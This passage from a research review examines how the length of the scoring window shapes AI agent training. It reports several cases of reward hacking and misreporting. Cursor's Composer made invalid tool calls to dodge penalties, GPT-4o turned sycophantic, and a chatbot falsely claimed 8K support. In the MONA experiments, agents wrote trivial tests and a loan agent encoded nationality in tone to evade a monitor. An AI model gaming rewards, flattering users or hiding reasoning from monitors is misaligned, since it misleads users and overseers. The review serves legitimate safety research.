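
| Training | Independent | Sequential | Reduction |
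|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19,600 tokens | 3,800 tokens | 81% |
| Single tasks | 14,800 tokens | 3,600 tokens | 76% |
| Seq-RL | 18,800 tokens | 8,700 tokens | 54% |

More training with resets did not make the reduction larger, and more than half of it remained after training without them. The model trained on single tasks after a long history wrote about 14,800 tokens per task in sequential runs, far more than the Seq-RL model, even though nobody rewarded it for later tasks. So scoring each task separately doesn't by itself make an agent do little work in a long session. Resets could still contribute by depriving agents of practice with long histories. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without resets from an earlier stage.

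Output is also a crude measure of effort, because an agent that already knows the code needs to write less. The number of steps spent running tests is more informative. In sequential runs, the Seq-RL model averaged 2.7 test steps per task, compared with 1.1 before the extra training and 1.2 after single-task training, so it saved work while checking more of what it did.

### Following a codebase through successive changes

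The testers in *No Reset* restored the code before each SWE-Bench Pro task, so the agents never had to build on their own earlier fixes, which they would have to do in ordinary software work. A one-off test can't distinguish a well-designed fix from a quick one that handles only the tested cases, because both can pass, even though the quick fix may make later changes much harder.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, measure it by having agents develop the same code over as many as 20 rounds. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real project, and the goal is to pass the tests for a version that came 233 days later on average. In each round, one agent examines the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. The round's score, a, is the fraction of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed so far. It is negative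 if the code passes fewer tests than it did at the start. The overall score for N rounds is

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

Here γ is at least 1. At γ = 1 the score is a plain average. Above 1, later rounds count for more, the opposite of discounting, and as γ grows the score approaches terminal scoring. In the earlier example of three plans for running a service, discounting at γ = 0.8 ranked the plan that neglected maintenance first and the rebuild last. Weighting the same ten days with γ = 1.25 reverses the order, with the rebuild scoring about 7.5, steady work 6 and neglect 3.7.

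The choice of γ also changed how real models ranked. GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models ranked lower as γ rose, and Kimi, GLM and Qwen models ranked higher. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the companies' training strategies differ, but it may be that some models solve the easy parts sooner. Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

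*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares work on a single evolving codebase with the same work on fresh copies. The benchmark has 98 milestones, such as adding a feature, from seven projects. Each milestone's score combines the share of new tests the agent gets to pass with how well it avoids breaking old ones. The overall score is a plain average over each project's milestones, and then over the projects. A bug that persists can lower the scores of several later milestones, so early mistakes can lower the overall score more than late ones, even though every milestone has the same weight. An average within one run favours early progress in a similar way.

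Models scored over 80% when every milestone started from a correct codebase, but when they had to build on their own code, the best score was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but the damage to existing features built up until it held back later work.

Effort followed a different pattern here than in *No Reset*. Early in a project, agents took slightly more turns per milestone than they did on a fresh copy. In the middle, they took fewer, with a median of about 0.83 times as many, because they already knew the code. The median then rose as they spent more time on accumulated errors. At the end, some agents kept editing frantically and others gave up. Deng and colleagues didn't test whether knowing that the project was nearly over affected this.

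*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 48 large tasks, each covering all the changes between one release of a project and the next. Every task starts from a clean release, so the benchmark doesn't test how an agent copes with its own earlier changes. It scores only the final code. Its partial-credit measure is the share of required tests that the agent fixes, but it drops to zero if any previously working test fails. On this measure, an agent that fixes 79 of 80 tests and breaks one old one scores the same as an agent that does nothing.

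GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of single fixes, but 22.9% on SWE-EVO. That drop shows the difficulty of larger tasks, not of work that carries over from one task to the next. Le and colleagues report GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result on SWE-EVO, but their full results list GLM-4.7 at 39.6% with one of the two agent frameworks they tried.

Asking for better code at the start may not keep it from getting worse as agents build on it. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs, which became more repetitive and concentrated more of their complexity in a few places. Different prompts could improve the first version but didn't stop the decline. Like the other codebase benchmarks, *SlopCodeBench* tested existing models, so it doesn't show what agents would learn if trainers rewarded them for code that stays easy to change.

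### Early speed and later complexity in real projects

Real projects show a similar conflict between short and long windows. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and compared their changes over time with those of similar projects that did not. In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. There were lasting increases of 30% in warnings from automatic code checkers and about 41% in a measure of how hard the code is to understand.

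The added complexity may also have slowed the projects down. In a further analysis, He and colleagues found that increases in warnings and complexity predicted fewer added lines the following month. But lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and the researchers could see only that someone had added a Cursor settings file, not how much anyone used Cursor afterwards. A team might also adopt Cursor for a burst of work that would have ended anyway, though the comparison with similar projects makes this less likely to explain the whole pattern.

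Agents that work more autonomously had longer-lasting benefits in some projects. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) separated projects where a coding agent was the first visible AI tool from those that already used AI code editors. The table shows the average change after projects started using an agent.

| Outcome | Agent was the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
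|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Code-checker warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the first group, lines added stayed at least 49% above the expected level for all six months after adoption. In the second, commits rose briefly, then fell to about 35% below the expected level by the sixth month. A one-month evaluation would have favoured the agent in both groups, but a longer one would have favoured it only in the first, and only if the extra complexity was acceptable. Complexity in the second group was already unusually high two months before adoption, so the agent may not have caused all of that increase.

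How a team sets up its agents may affect how much complexity rises. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed these projects by whether they stored files of shared instructions for AI tools, such as coding rules. Among projects where the agent came first, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. Teams that write instructions may also be more careful in other ways, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis to test.

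These field studies don't show that the agents wrote complex code because their trainers had scored each task separately. People chose the tasks and decided which changes to accept, and they may have been in a hurry. Evidence on long-term effects is also scarce. A review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), found 105 sources on short-term productivity and only 8 on long-term.

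## What do systems learn from feedback given within minutes or hours?

Cursor trains its own coding agent, Composer, partly on users' reactions, which usually arrive within an hour. This part of the training can't respond to problems that take months to appear, such as the extra complexity that built up in projects that adopted Cursor. Chatbot developers also use quick reactions, like a thumbs-up on a reply. These reactions are plentiful and come from real users, but a user may approve an edit before it breaks something or praise advice before acting on it.

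### Training a coding agent on its users

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where the computer is much easier to simulate than the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains its Composer model on real use, which avoids having to simulate the user. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

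The cycle is fast because training works best on data from the version being updated. The rewards are noisy even with current data, and older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
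| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Cursor gave no baseline rates or margins of error, and didn't say how long an edit had to last. The first two measures are probably close to what the model was rewarded for. They show that training moved the model in the intended direction, but they are weak evidence that the code was better a month later.

*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor makes such measurements when it tests changes to the software around its models. Cursor checks what fraction of an agent's edits remain in the code after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as a request for the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as a pasted error message. But a user who asks for the next feature before discovering a bug in the last one would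 look satisfied.

Users' criticism can also be unfair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system in which a language model records separately whether a developer's reply was negative and whether the criticism was reasonable. The system can mark a complaint as unfair if the agent followed its instructions and the developer still rejected the work.

Code can survive without being good. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that agent-written code in open-source projects was modified at a 16% lower rate than human code. But 26.3% of the modifications to agent code were corrections, compared with 23.0% for human code. Multiplying each modification rate by its share of corrections suggests that people corrected both kinds of code at about the same rate. The agents' code lasted longer mostly because people made fewer other changes, such as adapting it to new needs.

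### Events missing from the score

One way Cursor's Composer model learned to avoid bad scores was by making invalid tool calls, the requests it uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

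A discarded example causes no update, so it effectively scores 0. If a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average. Training therefore makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely and shifts probability to other actions, including broken calls.

The second problem arose because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't describe, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

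The short window doesn't explain the broken calls, because an example that Cursor discards would be left out of the score whether the company waited an hour or a month. The clarifying questions are a less clear case, because a user who wanted a feature by the evening would eventually notice that it was missing. But a longer window would have helped only if the score also counted work left undone. Both of Cursor's fixes changed what the score included, not how long the company waited for feedback.

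Leaving out data can distort training even when no users are involved. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites an experiment in which trainers ignored runs that exceeded the length limit, and outputs grew too quickly. In its own small-scale tests, Cursor saw no benefit from ignoring such runs, so it kept them in.

A much shorter window worked well for Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

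expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

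Both products let the model score 0 by not attempting something. That suits autocomplete, which should show nothing when the model can't tell what the programmer wants, but not an agent that someone has asked to fix a bug.

The short window itself could cause a different kind of failure, in which Composer learns to write edits that survive the first hour but cause trouble the following week. Jackson and colleagues report no such failure, but feedback from the first hour wouldn't reveal one. They argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people who need working code will object, and each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. This argument works well for problems that users notice quickly, but it doesn't cover those they notice only after the feedback has been collected.

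### Rarer but clearer feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. They predict that feedback will become "less frequent but also crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

Even a clearer verdict on the whole task doesn't show which actions led to it. Cursor trained its next model, Composer 2.5, partly on feedback about individual turns. If Composer called the wrong tool, for instance, Cursor gave a teacher model a hint that made it more likely to choose a valid one, then trained Composer towards the teacher's choice for that turn only. This can correct a visible mistake, but only after a person or system has identified it.

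Slower feedback also conflicts with frequent updates. If Cursor releases a version every five hours, feedback that arrives a day later applies to a model that is almost five versions old, and feedback that arrives after 30 days applies to one that is 144 versions old. Cursor would have to update less often or learn from data produced by older versions, and Cursor says learning from such data is less reliable.

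### A chatbot that pleased its users

OpenAI had a more serious problem with quick feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

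OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

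The ratings may not have been the only cause of the flattery. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. So the episode supports the idea that quick approval can teach a model to flatter, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

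Quick approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. A model that has learned to win approval will probably look better on a test that measures approval.

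As with Composer, part of the problem was that the score left something out. The expert testers had doubts before the release, so a test for sycophancy might have caught the problem without changing the window. A longer window would be more useful for effects that aren't visible in the reply itself, such as whether the user made a worse decision because of it.

OpenAI responded by promising to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness and also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but they don't show whether a user finds the chatbot useful or has become dependent on it.

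A quick reaction can predict return visits and still be a poor training goal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot with a model that predicts how often users will give a "love" reaction. These reactions correlated with long-term retention. Across ten past updates, the predicted and actual rates of love reactions had a correlation of 0.95. But the paper warns that, used alone, this reward would favour a positive tone too strongly, and recommends combining it with checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

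### Rating advice after seeing the result

Users can rate advice more accurately once they know how it turned out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such ratings produces a more useful adviser. Their main setting was an online shop where a chatbot could see the features of three products, but customers had to ask about any feature they needed, such as 8K resolution in a television.

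In training, a language model played both the customer and the judge. Under immediate feedback, it compared two conversations before learning whether the chosen product was suitable. Under hindsight feedback, it first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. Liang and colleagues measured the customer's real benefit, or utility, as follows:

- No purchase: 0
- A product that lacks the required feature: −1
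- A suitable product: the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $400 therefore gets 0.8.

Satisfaction rose during training with immediate feedback, but utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction and utility both rose with hindsight feedback, and a chatbot trained on it correctly said in the same example that none of the televisions had 8K.

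Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people making simulated purchases. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and their choices were used to calculate the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
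| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback also had no significant correlation with utility.

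This can work even if the simulated outcomes aren't perfectly accurate. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. If the simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims, exaggerating can't improve the simulated outcome. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by misleading the customer.

Participants learned the outcome within the same session, so their hindsight came from extra information rather than a long wait. This is practical when the outcome is whether a television has a certain feature. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with long and complicated consequences, such as a change of career. Their human test also gave no new information to people who bought nothing. If the chatbot had talked a customer out of a good purchase, the customer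 would never find out, so the second rating could miss the harm from excessive caution.

### Approval at the time and regret later

Real conversations show a similar gap between approval and regret, though the evidence is less direct. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A conversation had this potential if it could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

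To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of positive ratings with the sample average. The last column covers conversations with signs that the distortion had actually occurred, such as a user saying they had sent a message Claude wrote.

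| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, and some told Claude that the message hadn't sounded like them.

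The two columns describe different sets of conversations, so the ratings don't show the same people moving from approval to regret. The low ratings in the last column are also partly a result of the classification. Expressions of regret were often among the signs that a distortion had occurred, so those conversations were bound to include more unhappy users. The study could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, and Anthropic cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical of its users.

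The result for beliefs suggests that later feedback is more accurate only if the user has found out something in the meantime. Users who had adopted a conspiracy theory with Claude's encouragement mostly kept believing it, even when they had lost money or relationships by acting on it, and they continued to rate the conversations well. They might give the same answer if asked again a month later. In the shopping experiment, by contrast, buyers learned for certain whether the television had 8K.

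Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model shows the same bias as users' ratings. A preference model predicts which responses people would prefer, and trainers use its predictions as a source of reward. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model to select among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering responses. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, which may be why it didn't share the users' apparent preference, but it didn't reliably select against disempowering responses either. The study shows what users' thumbs ratings would reward, but the researchers did not train a chatbot on those ratings to see what it would learn.

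## Can a short training window keep an agent safe?

A short training window can miss slow harms, but it also gives an agent less reason to plan them. Suppose an agent that runs a service could switch off an alarm on Monday so that nobody records Thursday's outage. If one score covers the whole week, switching off the alarm raises that score, so training reinforces it. If training rewards each action only for its immediate result, Thursday's score has no effect on what the agent learns to do on Monday.

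This would be deliberate myopia, unlike the accidental kind that comes from setting γ too low. But an agent that learns only from immediate results has no reason to do useful maintenance either. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to keep some of the foresight.

### Foresight from an overseer

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps earn a high score together that neither could earn alone. Training works as follows:

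1. The agent takes an action and receives any immediate reward.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or another model, judges how useful the action will be later, without seeing what actually follows.
3. The trainer adds this judgement, called approval, to the immediate reward.
4. The trainer treats each step as a separate episode, so the total for a step affects only the action taken on that step.

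The two kinds of training therefore maximise different things:

- Ordinary training: immediate reward + expected later rewards
- MONA: immediate reward + approval

*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the method, explains that an agent can get foresight from ordinary training or from an overseer. Ordinary training finds whatever early actions lead to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why they work. Under MONA, an action earns credit for its future effects only if the overseer expects it to help.

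Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes a program that must pass them. An overseer who checks only that each test is correct gives 0.8 to both thorough and trivial tests. The program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so the agent earns 1.8 for writing trivial tests and 1.4 for writing thorough ones. Under MONA, the agent earns 0.8 for writing either kind, so it has no reason to make its tests trivial.

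The overseer in this example doesn't need to know that trivial tests are a problem. But MONA gives the agent no reason to write thorough tests either, so those tests have to come from the model's existing habits or from a better overseer.

### Three tests against ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues tried this coding task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. The agent wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, and another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

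After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was clearly cheating. On a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward, but the MONA agents wrote better code, as measured by separate tests that neither group had seen.

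The second task was about hidden reasoning. The agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

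The ordinary agents scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant earned only $355 a year more than she spent. When the application listed her as Welsh, which meant the right answer was to accept, the agent praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio" in the summary. When it listed her as English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities in the applications sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but did not affect the MONA agents' scores, which were close to 0.4.

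The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the ordinary agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so they can only be used to compare windows of one and two steps. The third task, Camera Dropbox, allowed up to 50 steps on a small grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box.

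*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released and adds a small experiment with an imperfect overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (Heath) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exact approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the overseer was unrealistically good. In a separate experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop. So MONA can remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as make the agent less likely to find one.

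Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers. One predicted the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking, and the reward was the difference between them. The result in the table is the best from a set of short pilot runs, mostly with one random seed each. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and failed the task most of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that can't do the task has little opportunity to hack it. Training a classifier to recognise hacking also requires someone to identify examples of it, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

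Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps of reward the agent optimised. Longer windows made the agent more likely to block the camera, but helped it finish the task when approval was noisy. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate window gave good performance without hacking. The agent ignored all rewards beyond the window, whereas discounting only shrinks distant rewards.

### Why approval can't use outcomes

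An overseer could judge actions more accurately by watching what happens next, but this can bring back multi-step hacking. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision of a separate model, which read the agent's summary and did not change during training. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed that model towards the right answer for the applicant's nationality, so it no longer needed to coordinate with its own later step.

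This appears to conflict with the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which ratings based on simulated outcomes produced a more honest chatbot. One difference is that the chatbot's claims couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution, whereas the loan agent's summary influenced the decision that determined its approval. Simulated outcomes are safer when the agent can't affect them in ways the evaluators would object to. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer to exclude simulated outcomes for very capable agents and to deal with flattery by other means.

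A very accurate forecast can cause the same problem as an observed outcome. Suppose the loan agent's overseer asks a prediction market how much reward each summary will lead to. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high reward. If the overseer approves the summary because of that forecast, training reinforces the hack. The overseer therefore has to ask whether an action will help in a way people would endorse, not just how much reward it will bring.

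How strictly to exclude outcomes depends on the task. One commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action when an agent uses a computer. If the agent clicks "Menu" when it should be booking a table, the overseer can reward it for going back. The agent might waste some clicks but could still make the booking. The next screen reveals much less than the final result would, so showing it creates less opportunity for long plans.

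### Hacks that take one step

MONA doesn't stop the agent from taking an action that earns too much reward by itself. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. It could do this on the last step without any earlier preparation. A separate penalty for long programs made this trick less rewarding.

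A chatbot can learn from users' ratings to flatter them. This is also a one-step hack, so a short window doesn't prevent it. MONA could make persuasion more valuable, because the agent depends on the overseer's opinion of each action. Letting the agent explain its plan may help the overseer recognise a good idea, but it also gives the agent a chance to mislead.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to catch and less harmful than multi-step ones, because a single action gives an agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation. This depends on how much the agent can do in one step. An overseer can judge a single click fairly well, but an agent can do a lot of damage if the step is "write and release this software". The researchers recommend keeping each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and it can't cause unacceptable harm.

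Even with small steps, MONA removes a reason for training to produce harmful multi-step plans but doesn't rule them out. Each step of such a plan might look good to the overseer. A trained model might also have goals of its own that extend past the current step, and choose an action now that commits it to a later plan.

### A longer window outside the algorithm

A learner trained only on immediate reward can still end up acting for the long term if something else selects among learners. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

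| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next one. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time and average −0.5, although it would average 0 if it always cooperated.

Learners trained in the ordinary way with γ = 0 almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, compares them at regular intervals, and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, even though each still trained with γ = 0.

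This happens because the inner algorithm and the outer process reward different things. Within one learner, each update makes defection more likely. But a learner that happens to keep cooperating has a higher reward when the learners are compared, because it benefits from its own earlier cooperation. The outer process then copies that learner, along with its tendency to cooperate. Cooperation became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with more frequent comparisons.

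This can also happen without a longer window. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher. Krueger and colleagues also used a different outer process, which adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over an interval. With that process, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

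The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer process. In three of five runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its previous action, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. It therefore credited the current action with a reward that came from the previous one. Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, even in a very simple task.

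### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. With ten learners, the trainer makes ten copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates gives up 0.5, and the next learner to use that copy gains 1. Cooperation therefore helps a competitor, so the outer process no longer favours it.

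In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without population-based training. It worked less well when there were ten learners and a comparison after every step. Those learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. The recommender was scored on predicting which articles people would click, and it could make clicks easier to predict by changing people's interests or driving away users who were hard to predict. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. This extra change appeared only in fairly accurate recommenders. Below about 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would affect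 users, it shows how selection can strengthen such an effect, but not how large the effect is on a real news site.

### When people choose which models survive

Developers can select models over a longer window than their training algorithm uses. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a chatbot on immediate ratings of single replies, releases each to some of its users, and keeps the version with the most users after three months. No training update uses the three-month result, but the company has still selected for it. If one version retains users by making them dependent on it, the company may choose that version. The effective window can therefore extend beyond a single training run, the limit Carlsmith gives for direct pressure from training.

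This selection is probably much weaker than training. If the ten versions' results follow a bell curve, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The company can choose only among existing differences, while training can make thousands of small changes in the same direction. But the effect of selection accumulates if the company builds each new set of ten versions from the previous winner. Population-based training did this automatically and often. Krueger and colleagues did not test whether people choosing between model releases have a similar effect.

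Developers could also accidentally let long-term outcomes back into MONA's training. Suppose they tell the overseer to reward actions that look commercially sensible, then revise its instructions whenever the resulting agent earns too little. After enough revisions, the overseer may approve of whatever raised profits, including tricks that nobody has recognised as such. Each update would still use only one step, but the developers would be choosing the approval rule by its long-term results.

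### What a short window costs

The main argument against myopic training is that it gives up one of reinforcement learning's most useful abilities, finding good plans that nobody thought of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later understood how good it was. Ordinary training can reinforce such a move because it leads to wins. Under MONA, an overseer who thought it was a mistake would have given it low approval, and the agent would probably have learned not to play it.

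The same loss could occur in ordinary work. If an agent proposes taking a service down for five days to rebuild it, the overseer has to decide immediately whether the rebuild will be worthwhile. A trainer who scored the whole month could judge the rebuild by its results. A cautious overseer might reject most rebuilds, including many good ones, and the agent would learn to make small repairs instead.

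One reply is that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it. The overseer only has to recognise that the rebuild makes sense once the agent has proposed it. The overseer can also take much longer than the agent, for instance by commissioning research on a proposal during training. When work takes decades to show results, nobody can wait for the outcome, so every training method has to rely on someone's prediction.

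Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can do better than copying an expert. Suppose approval equals the reward the expert could expect to earn by taking over after the agent's action. At every step, the agent then picks the action that would leave the expert in the best position. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert from every starting point. If approval instead reflects what an optimal policy would earn, MONA finds an optimal policy.

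These proofs show that one-step training doesn't have to make an agent incompetent, but they assume that approval is exactly right. They also measure success by the same reward as ordinary training, so approval that guarantees the highest score doesn't guarantee safety. If the reward has a loophole, the best possible policy may use it, and approval based on that policy would teach the agent to use it too.

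Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how far the developers trust their score. Go has an exact score, so a surprising winning move is a good move, and a short window would only hinder the agent. In a research project, a surprising plan with a high score might be a discovery or might exploit a mistake in the evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for most systems available in 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

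## How should the window for a deployed agent be chosen?

An operator that scores an agent on results, rather than on an overseer's forecast of them, has to decide how long to wait. That depends mainly on how long consequences take to appear. Suppose the harm from a careless shortcut surfaces after an exponential delay averaging 30 days, which means that hidden harm has the same chance of surfacing every day. If the operator watches for W days after the shortcut, the share of the harm that counts towards the score is

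share counted = 1 − e^(−W/30)

This comes to about 21% for a 7-day window, 63% for 30 days and 95% for 90 days.

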